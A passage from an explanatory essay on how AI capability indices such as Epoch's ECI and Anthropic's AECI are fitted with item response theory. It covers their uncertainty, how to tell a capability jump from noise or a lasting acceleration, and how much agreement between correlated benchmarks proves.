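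The calculation uses the two-parameter formula from item response theory, treating each benchmark as a single item. The expected score depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2, and the easier one has a difficulty of 130. A model that scores 88% on the easier benchmark has a capability of 140. If the same model scores 4.7% on the harder benchmark, its capability is 15 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 155. A second model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 160. The evaluator can now compare this second model with every model that took only the easier benchmark.

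One shared model is enough here because the evaluator already knows the slopes. Without known slopes, the evaluator needs at least two shared models of different capability, and more than two to average out errors in their scores. The scores must also be well away from 0% and 100%, because near those limits a small error greatly changes the estimated difficulty. For example, a shared model with a capability of 130 would score 0.7% on the harder benchmark, and scoring one percentage point higher would lower that benchmark's estimated difficulty from 155 to 150.

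In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini links two benchmarks in this way. At its medium reasoning setting, it scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.2, FrontierMath would be about 14 points harder on the capability scale.

Two indices can't share a scale when few such links exist between them, even if they use the same formula. Anthropic's version of the ECI relies mostly on internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a summary of the company's system card, explains that this version's values therefore aren't comparable with the public ones.

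### Fitting the first version

Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a complete table would contain. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to connect the rest. Epoch produced some of the scores itself with a consistent setup and took the others from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models.

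A computer then searched for the values that best reproduced the table. It started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicted each score, and adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to reduce the sum of squared errors. The search took a few seconds.

Ho and colleagues also added a small penalty for large values, known as *regularization*. It makes little difference for most models but, like a prior, it keeps the estimate finite for a model with perfect scores.

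Like θ, the scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

To show how uncertain an estimate was, they moved one model's estimated capability away from its best value until the total error of the fit grew by 5%. If a model has few informative scores, its estimate can move a long way before that happens, so it gets a long error bar. The bars are useful for comparing models, but they aren't confidence intervals, because the 5% threshold is arbitrary and nobody can say how likely the true value is to lie inside the bar.

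### The current index

The ECI has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch now fits them with a Bayesian procedure, described in its *Methodology*, that finds a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best one. The priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a very wide range, so they hardly favour any value. A model's ECI is the average of its plausible values, and the reported interval covers the middle 90%.

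The procedure also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes that the noise shrinks near the floor and ceiling. If scores typically differ from the prediction by 10 percentage points when the predicted score is 50%, they differ by 2.7 points when it is 98.2%. The first version treated a one-point miss the same everywhere, so the new one gives more weight to small differences near the ceiling. That helps if the differences are real, but it also means that a few wrong answer keys distort the estimates more.

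Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The resulting scale has no maximum, like an Elo rating. The table shows some of the values Epoch published in September 2026.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
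| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |

Only 1.4 points separate the first four models, and each interval is about six points wide, so there is little reason to be confident about their order. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so an error of three points corresponds to between two and three months of progress.

Overlapping intervals can make a comparison between models look less certain than it is, though. Each interval describes a model's position relative to the two anchor models, which have no uncertainty by definition. If the hardest benchmarks are more difficult than Epoch estimated, all the models that do well on them should move up together, and the gaps between those models may hardly change. GPT-5.1 has a much narrower interval partly because it is close to an anchor.

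Some intervals are very lopsided. The one for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 140.5 to 157.8 around an estimate of 143.8. One or two scores far above the rest could produce such an interval, and its high upper end is more a sign of conflicting data than evidence that the model has frontier-level capability.

### Between benchmarks and beyond them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof". We can see when this is true by calculating the expected scores of stronger models on the two invented benchmarks.

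| Capability | Score on easier benchmark (difficulty 130) | Score on harder benchmark (difficulty 155) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50.0% | 0.7% |
| 140 | 88.1% | 4.7% |
| 150 | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 73.1% |
| 170 | 99.97% | 95.3% |

Models with capability scores of 150 and 160 differ by 46 percentage points on the harder benchmark and by less than two on the easier one. An evaluator who has the harder benchmark is *interpolating*, because both models fall in a range where some linked benchmark still has headroom. A one-percentage-point error in the stronger model's score on the harder benchmark changes its estimated capability by only about a quarter of a point.

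Without the harder benchmark, a drop of one percentage point on the easier one, from 99.8% to 98.8%, would lower the stronger model's estimated capability from 160 to 152. A single faulty item in 100 could cause that drop. The evaluator is now *extrapolating*, using the assumed shape of the curve to estimate the capability of a model that has passed every benchmark.

The data fit more than one shape about equally well. Ho and colleagues also fitted their scores with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. If we replace both S-curves in the example with straight lines that are equally steep in the middle, the harder benchmark still puts the two models at about 150 and 160. The easier one now puts them at 139.6 and 140.0, which shrinks the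 gap from ten points to 0.4.

The capability estimated from a perfect score depends even more on assumptions. Epoch's procedure can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so it counts one as 99.9%. With only the easier benchmark left, the most probable capability after a perfect score would depend on how noisy that benchmark was. It would be 157 if scores near 50% typically missed the prediction by 5 percentage points, 152 if they missed by 10, and 146 if they missed by 20. Counting the perfect score as 99.99% would raise the 152 to 155.

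Epoch AI includes a model in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on every benchmark would therefore get no ECI, which is better than getting a misleading one. Epoch estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so the index can keep measuring stronger models only if evaluators keep adding harder benchmarks and test enough models on both the old and the new ones.

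Some benchmarks still leave room for higher scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of knowledge work, and 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The model scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, which tests computer use, so that benchmark has much less room left.

A new benchmark takes time to restore precision. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any models have done well on them yet. The capability estimate for the first model to do well may therefore be too high. If Epoch estimated the difficulty of the harder benchmark in the example at 160 instead of 155, a model that scored 73% on it would get a capability estimate of 165. That estimate could then fall as other models took the benchmark,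 even though the model hadn't changed.

The slope also affects how long a benchmark remains useful. Epoch gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. If their scores are equally noisy, ARC-AGI is more informative near that difficulty, but it loses this advantage by an ECI of about 162, and WeirdML is more informative for stronger models.

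### What moves a model's number

Models have different strengths, so a missing benchmark score can bias a model's capability estimate as well as make it less certain. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A Claude model with a coding score and no GeoBench score would therefore tend to get a higher ECI than the same model with both.

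Developers can take advantage of this by publishing only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and offsets it by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. This should reduce the bias, though least for new models that few outsiders have tested.

A developer can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks. To look for this, Ho and colleagues compared two groups of benchmarks: those that at least one of eight large developers had reported, and those that none of the eight had reported. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the groups similar in difficulty. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is between two and three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences about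 as large, so the result may be due to chance.

That test is reassuring about models on average, but it could miss a few developers who optimize heavily for benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more than others. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models.

The choice of benchmarks affects every model's place on the scale. Ho and colleagues point out that their method uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information. Their collection also leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch can include only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, which excludes Elo ratings and other open-ended measures, even though some of those can still distinguish between the strongest models.

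Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show how much the choice of benchmarks changes a particular model's score. In Lee's figures, for example, the order of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reverses on software benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. Epoch rescales all three indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

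Faulty items also make the strongest models look closer in capability on the joint scale than they are. Suppose 10% of the items in the harder invented benchmark have wrong answer keys, and the evaluator still uses a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2.

| True capability | Score with faulty items | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.2% | 149.3 |
| 160 | 65.8% | 158.3 |
| 170 | 85.7% | 164.0 |
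| 180 | 89.4% | 165.7 |

The gap between the last two models shrinks from 10 points to less than two. All four scores also lie between 10% and 90%, so the benchmark would count as having headroom for all four models under Epoch's entry rule. Correcting the items would solve the problem only if the evaluator retested the models or treated the corrected version as a separate benchmark. Otherwise, models tested after the correction would look stronger than those tested before it.

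ECI values can be compared safely only within the same edition. Epoch estimates all the models together, so any new score can change the ECI of models that nobody has retested. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 160. By September, their values were 162.5 and 161.7. Comparing Fable 5's June value with Opus 5's September value of 161.6 would put Opus 5 ahead, although the September estimates put Fable 5 ahead.

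Changes to the anchors can have a larger effect. At launch, Epoch assigned a score of 150 to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. According to Aigazine, Epoch later began to use each model's best result across all settings. If GPT-5's best setting had scored 152 on the old scale, resetting that score to 150 would lower another model's score from 163 to 160. Using the best result also favours models tested in many settings, because each extra setting is another chance of a lucky score.

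### How well the index predicts other results

Ho and colleagues checked whether a single capability value per model could reproduce the scores used in the fit. It explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the method fits data it already used, so they are weak evidence of how well it would do on a new benchmark.

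They also refitted the index 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The median rate of improvement at the frontier was 0.54 units a year, nearly the same as with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This supports the general trend more than it supports the order of two similar models, which can change while the trend stays the same.

Ho and colleagues ran a harder check using METR's time horizons, which come from a separate set of tasks. They used about 60% of the models to find a formula that converts capability into a horizon, then tested it on the other 40%. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon, and a very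 close fit can easily arise by chance with so few.

When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had September ECI values of 155.0 and 153.3, so by this rule Opus 4.6 should have a horizon about 26% longer. METR estimated its horizon to be twice as long as GPT-5.2's, but the interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate is too wide to tell whether the rule has failed.

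Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions dictate the size of these intervals, as they do with IQ. The objection is right about the unit. Ten points always change the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor because the model assumes the S-curve. A different curve fitted to the same scores could stretch the scale in some places and compress it in others.

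The choice also affects historical comparisons. When Ho and colleagues included models from before 2023, they estimated an improvement of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many users were more impressed by the earlier improvement. They suggest that the later one felt smaller because there were many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that their estimates for the oldest models are unreliable because few benchmarks connect those models to the rest.

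## Telling a capability jump from noise or a lasting acceleration

When a new model scores far above the previous one on an index such as the ECI, the gap could reflect a one-time jump in capability, measurement noise, or the start of a lasting acceleration. The difference matters for safety planning because a single jump brings dangerous capabilities a few months early, while a permanent doubling of the rate of progress halves the remaining wait.

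### Testing one model against the trend

The evaluator first chooses a scale on which past progress was roughly a straight line, such as ECI points or the logarithm of the time horizon. They fit a line to the earlier models and read off the score it predicts for the new model's release date. The new model has to stay out of the fit, because it would pull the line towards itself. The last step is to compare the gap with its uncertainty:

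$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{predicted}}{\sqrt{SE_{\text{trend}}^2 + SE_{\text{model}}^2}}$$

Here SE_trend is the standard error of the prediction, and SE_model is the standard error of the new model's own score.

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. A model released four months after the last one should gain 5 points, but it gains 9, which is 4 more than expected. If the trend is based on eight models released three months apart, and their scores typically lie 1.5 points off the line, the prediction has a standard error of about 1.2. If the new model's score has a standard error of 1.6, the combined error is 2. The excess is two standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

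Now suppose the new model solves nearly everything in the benchmarks behind the index, which raises the combined error to 6. The same 4-point lead over the trend is only 0.67 standard errors, and chance would produce a lead at least that large about one time in four. To reach two standard errors, the model would have to beat the trend by 12 points, nearly ten months of progress. Failing to detect a jump when the benchmarks are saturated is therefore very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

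Testing many models makes it more likely that noise in one result will look like a capability jump. If an evaluator tests 20 models that are all exactly on trend, and their errors are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one will score at least two standard errors above the trend.

### When a jump looks like a steeper slope

Several models above the old trend are better evidence of a real change than one, but they don't show whether the change was a one-time jump or a lasting acceleration. Suppose a developer releases models 4, 8 and 12 months after some date, and they score 10, 15 and 20 points above the trend's level on that date. A one-time jump of 5 points, followed by progress at the old rate of 15 points a year, fits these scores exactly. Faster progress of 21.4 points a year, with no jump, also fits fairly well.

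| Months after the break | Jump of 5, then 15 a year | No jump, 21.4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| 12 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
| 24 | 35.0 | 42.9 |

The two accounts differ by at most 3 points in the first year, so an evaluator couldn't reject either with a standard error of 2 on each score. By the end of the second year they are 8 points apart. Someone who considered only the steeper line would report a 43% acceleration, even though the developer progressed at the same rate before and after the jump.

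The evaluator can fit a jump and a new slope together, but this takes more data. With five models spread evenly over a year and an error of 2 points on each score, the new slope has a standard error of 2.5 points a year. With an error of 6 points on each score, the standard error is 7.6 points a year, which is more than the difference of 6.4 between slopes of 15 and 21.4.

Both accounts also depend on when the change is supposed to have happened. An evaluator who looks at the chart first will put the break where the line seems to bend. Suppose they test ten dates at the usual 5% level. If the tests were independent, a steady trend would show a "significant" break at one or more dates about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The evaluator will also tend to overestimate the size of the change, because the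 date they choose often follows scores that were low by chance or precedes scores that were high by chance.

One way to avoid mistaking noise for a break in the trend is to choose the break date for a reason outside the scores, such as a change in how developers train their models. Another is to simulate thousands of histories with a constant slope and realistic noise, search each for its best break date, and count how often the break is at least as large as the one in the real data.

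### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew 90% faster from April 2024 onwards than over the previous two years. The original GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and by April 2024 the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had reached only 127.3. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was at 154.0.

The size of the change is less certain than the scores suggest. The interval around the original GPT-4's score runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so the slope before the break is hard to estimate, and any error in it also affects the ratio between the slopes before and after the break. The break also comes at the end of a nearly flat year, where a search for the sharpest bend would be likely to place it. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, 40%, in METR's time horizons and dated it to October 2024.

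Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a harder test, judging each trend by how well it predicts scores that weren't used to fit it. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record, checked the curves' predictions for the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that bends to follow noise does badly on this test. The researchers applied the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML.

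On the first three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and their line was two to three times as steep, which suggests both a jump and an acceleration. Dividing the models by type also avoids having to search for the date when the trend changed, although the researchers already knew that reasoning models had done well.

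Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI says it can't give a precise growth rate. The test also can't isolate a cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The evidence for an acceleration in 2024 is strong in those fields, but nobody has shown that it extends to work that is harder to check.

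### Anthropic's index and the Mythos jump

The argument about 2026 is mostly about one developer, Anthropic, which tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch index. The AECI draws mostly on internal benchmarks and covers models that the public has never used. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that a different but reasonable choice of benchmarks would make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It also notes that most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, so its score was less certain than those of earlier models.

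In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a line through eight earlier models, ending with Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, which is within the error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate. The 5.8-point gap is nearly three standard errors if the combined error was 2 points, but only about one if saturation had raised the error to 6.

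Anthropic also expressed the change as a ratio of slopes, which depended heavily on the break date. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the Mythos Preview card gave a ratio of 1.86 with one date and 4.28 with another. The same score can produce such different ratios because the rate depends on how long the gain took. By a rough calculation, if the model gained its extra 5.8 points over six months, progress in that period was 1.9 times the old rate, compared with 3.6 times if it gained them over two months. Neither ratio helps much in predicting how the next model will perform. Anthropic attributed the upward bend to advances by its human researchers, not to help from AI.

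*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* then converts the jump into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours. This estimate is very rough. A jump a quarter smaller would convert to 53 hours, and METR's own tasks supported only a lower bound of 16 hours.

Anthropic's later estimates were lower than the 4.28. thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5x from the Opus 5.5 card in September and about 1.7x from the Haiku 5.5 card. Comparing these estimates doesn't show whether progress sped up or slowed down between cards, because each new card adds models to the calculation.

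### METR's measurement and its judgment

METR's report of 5 November 2026 added models that outsiders couldn't have measured. The Indian Express lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The report also includes an unreleased model from 2022. Anthropic had already disclosed Model 2 in August and said it had no plans to release the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

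With these models included, METR estimated that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, the new one is about 29, with an interval of 23 to 42. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the 1.9 estimate is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 because it includes the newer unreleased models.

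METR also gave a broader judgment, which is easy to confuse with this measurement because the central figures are so close. In a passage quoted by thezvi, METR writes that Anthropic is "likely" improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This estimate is the staff's opinion after weighing everything they had seen, including interviews and internal data on training. The range from 1.3x to 3x isn't a statistical interval, and outsiders can't recalculate it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

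Outsiders can check very little of the reasoning behind the judgment. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's roughly 100-page report. According to thezvi, this included the detailed list of the data METR had seen and its analysis of what might slow progress. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That may well be a good reason, but readers have only the AECI chart and must trust METR for the rest.

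The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the AECI analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and that almost every version still gave around 2x. That is reassuring about the central estimate, but Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the results varied across methods by more than the published interval. An interval from one method covers noise in the scores but leaves out uncertainty from the choice of method. The interval is also too narrow if METR picked October 2025 partly because the chart bends there and then treated the date as known.

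The ratio also depends on the slow period METR uses as its baseline. Infobae reports that METR itself cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If Anthropic's normal rate were 19 points a year rather than 15, the current rate of 29 would be an acceleration of 1.5x.

This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats two years of progress in one year as a threshold that calls for stronger protections. In August, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR estimated it at 1.97 from the company's private numbers. An estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the speed-up is above or below 2. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold, basing this partly on what it expects from its next models.

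### Other readings of the same scores

The most sceptical reading considers only publicly available models. thezvi grants that one could make a valid case from those models for a one-time jump at Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

It is unclear how much evidence those models add. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Each may be a version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart, in which case it is hardly independent evidence. Also, if the chart dated older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of their training, a two-month difference would create an apparent gain of 2.5 points at the old rate.

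Marcus made a related argument in the spring, pointing out that Mythos was close to the trend on the ECI. It was well above the trend on Anthropic's own index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) considered whether Mythos was a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or the result of a one-off rise in training compute. Todd also noted the conflict between the two indices. Both can be right, because Anthropic's models could move ahead of Anthropic's past trend while only drawing level with the industry's.

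Progress at the public frontier fits this explanation. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and Lee's figure for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is 166. That is a rise of about 15 points a year, close to the rate since 2024. Rodriguez says that Anthropic's speed-up does look smaller when its models are compared with other companies'. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up or may have tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals had. Rodriguez adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli looked into this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

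A more moderate reading is that there was both a jump and an acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Rodriguez describes, points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Excluding that gain, he estimates an acceleration of about 1.4x. dprkay gets 1.63x by fitting a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it, or 1.69x if the new slope starts ten weeks later. These are informal fits to a published chart, but they are more flexible than a fit with a single bend.

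METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but this may not count against Ord. As dprkay suggests, compute could have grown steadily over the whole period even if some models fell below the trend, with Mythos on it and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 well below. Anthropic's training compute figures would settle this, but they aren't public.

The readings imply fairly similar results for the past year but different results for the next one. The table is based on an old rate of 15 points a year and the assumption that each reading's current rate continues.

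| Reading | Points gained in the next year | Equivalent at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at Mythos only | 15 | 12 months |
| Ord, 1.4x after the jump | 21 | 17 months |
| dprkay, 1.63x after the jump | 24 | 20 months |
| METR, 1.9x | 29 | 23 months |

The first row is the hardest to defend, because Anthropic's models have improved faster than the old rate since Mythos. dprkay, who leans towards a jump, agrees that METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone. Choosing between the other rows is much harder. dprkay guesses that the rate was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2x, so even a straight line after the break may be too simple.

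Rodriguez passes on a reply to Ord from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. This is a fair defence of METR's judgment, but it doesn't make the scores any more useful for telling a jump from a lasting acceleration.

### What a stretched scale can do

Every slope in this dispute is calculated as if a point at the top of the index represented as much progress as a point lower down. Time horizons show how much the choice of scale matters. The horizon rose from about six hours for GPT-5.2 to 12 for Opus 4.6, which was as large a gain in hours as all earlier progress combined, but was one more doubling after the six or seven since GPT-4.

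Whether an index shows an acceleration can depend on how its scale is defined. Suppose the best model scores 100, 115, 130 and 160 in four successive years, so that the yearly gain doubles in the last year. If we relabel the scale so that every two points above 130 count as one, the scores become 100, 115, 130 and 145, which form a straight line. The models' ranking and their answers to the benchmark questions stay the same. Stretching the upper part of the scale instead would turn a steady trend into an acceleration.

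The distances between scores on the ECI and AECI depend on an assumed S-curve, which real benchmarks follow only roughly. Benchmark designers also tend to build new tests to separate current models, so the top of the scale is based on different tests from the bottom. If the tests at the top deviate from the curve differently from those at the bottom, the top may be stretched or squeezed.

This objection is strong against exact ratios. It is weaker as an explanation for the bend itself, because the distortion would have to begin at just the level that Anthropic's models had reached in October 2025. A distorted scale should produce a bend whenever any developer's models pass that level, whereas a change inside Anthropic should produce one only in Anthropic's models. The steady rise of the public frontier suggests that the ECI isn't badly stretched above 150, but the AECI uses its own benchmarks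 and could still be distorted. Outsiders could run this test on the AECI only if Anthropic published other companies' scores on it.

Changing the spacing of the scale doesn't change the order of the models, so Mythos Preview would still score higher than Opus 4.7, which came out later. It is also fairly safe to say that Anthropic advanced further on its index in the past year than in the year before, unless the scale is badly distorted. The size of the speedup matters most for forecasts, but the index doesn't reliably show whether progress is now 1.9 or 1.4 times the old rate.

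Results from more models will help show whether progress is now 1.4 or 1.9 times as fast as before, but how soon depends on how precise the benchmarks are. If the old rate was 15 points a year, the two trend lines would move apart by 7.5 points a year. With a combined standard error of 2 points, they would be two standard errors apart after about six months. With a combined standard error of 6 points, that would take about 19 months.

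## How much agreement between correlated evaluations proves

When one index leaves a question open, such as how fast Anthropic's models are improving, evaluators usually look for others that agree with it. The usual reason, as Kearns puts it, is that any one mathematics benchmark may be faulty, but an estimate based on many should be better "simply by the law of large numbers". This works only if the benchmarks are wrong in different ways. If the same flaw inflates a model's score on all of them, averaging the scores won't remove the error.

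### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Scores on different benchmarks can move together because they depend on the same capability. A combined index such as the ECI relies on this, since one number couldn't summarize benchmarks that had nothing in common. Scores can also move together because their errors are correlated, where an error is the gap between the capability a benchmark implies and the model's true capability. Averaging reduces the errors particular to one benchmark, but not those that all the benchmarks share.

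Suppose *k* evaluations have errors of equal variance, and the correlation between any two of the errors is ρ (rho). Their average is only as precise as the average of this many evaluations with unrelated errors:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

For ten evaluations with ρ = 0.6, this is 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

| Number of evaluations | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
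| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

As *k* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.6, no number of evaluations is worth more than 1.7 independent ones.

If each of the ten evaluations has a standard error of 3 ECI points, their average has a standard error of 0.95 when the errors are unrelated and 2.4 when ρ = 0.6. If ρ is 0.6 but an evaluator assumes the errors are unrelated, they would publish a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.9 points, which would contain the true value only about 56% of the time.

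The correlation between scores is the wrong input for this formula, because the same score correlation can arise from very different correlations between errors. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. Suppose again that each benchmark has a standard error of 3 points. If the models' true capabilities have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, the scores correlate at about 0.73 even though the errors are unrelated. If that standard deviation is only 2 points, the scores correlate at about 0.72 when the errors correlate at 0.6.

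How strongly two benchmarks correlate depends partly on which models are included. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years tend to correlate more strongly, because models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Two benchmarks can rank those two models in the same order and still rank this year's models differently.

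Some shared errors are harmless. If every benchmark overrates every model by 5 points, the gaps between models stay correct. Shared errors distort comparisons when they favour some models over others, and trends when they grow over time.

### Where shared errors come from

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that software can mark, and models do get better at these tasks. Evaluators make an error when they treat the scores as evidence about work that software can't mark. Adding an eleventh programming benchmark to ten others repeats the error, because software marks that one too.

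Training for known benchmarks has a similar effect. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that AI developers optimize against benchmarks, and that benchmark designers know what current models can do. Psychologists who test people don't face this feedback loop. A developer that buys practice tasks resembling one software benchmark will probably raise its model's scores on several others, so all of these scores would overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar software.

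Leaked items are a bigger problem when a leak affects more than one benchmark. Two benchmarks that take questions from the same public competitions can leak together. If a model's training data includes the answers to one, it may well include the answers to the other.

The harness can push many scores in the same direction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, note that changing the harness can shift a score by more than five points, whereas rerunning a model with identical prompts typically shifts it by one to three. If an evaluator runs ten benchmarks in a harness that discards a model's earlier reasoning, all ten scores will be too low for that model. Rerunning the benchmarks in the same harness will make the result look more certain but won't correct it.

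Indices can also share data. According to the reader's summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's index also draws on Epoch's public dataset. *WeirdML Time Horizons* mentions that WeirdML has METR's support and is one of the ECI's inputs. A mistake in a public score can therefore affect both Epoch's index and Anthropic's, and agreement between them comes partly from counting the same data twice.

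This makes disagreement between overlapping indices more interesting. Mythos scored well above the trend on Anthropic's index but close to it on the ECI. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while the ECI depends more on progress in difficult mathematics. If he is right, the size of the jump depended on which kind of test each index weighted most.

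### Whether the 2024 acceleration is a common artefact

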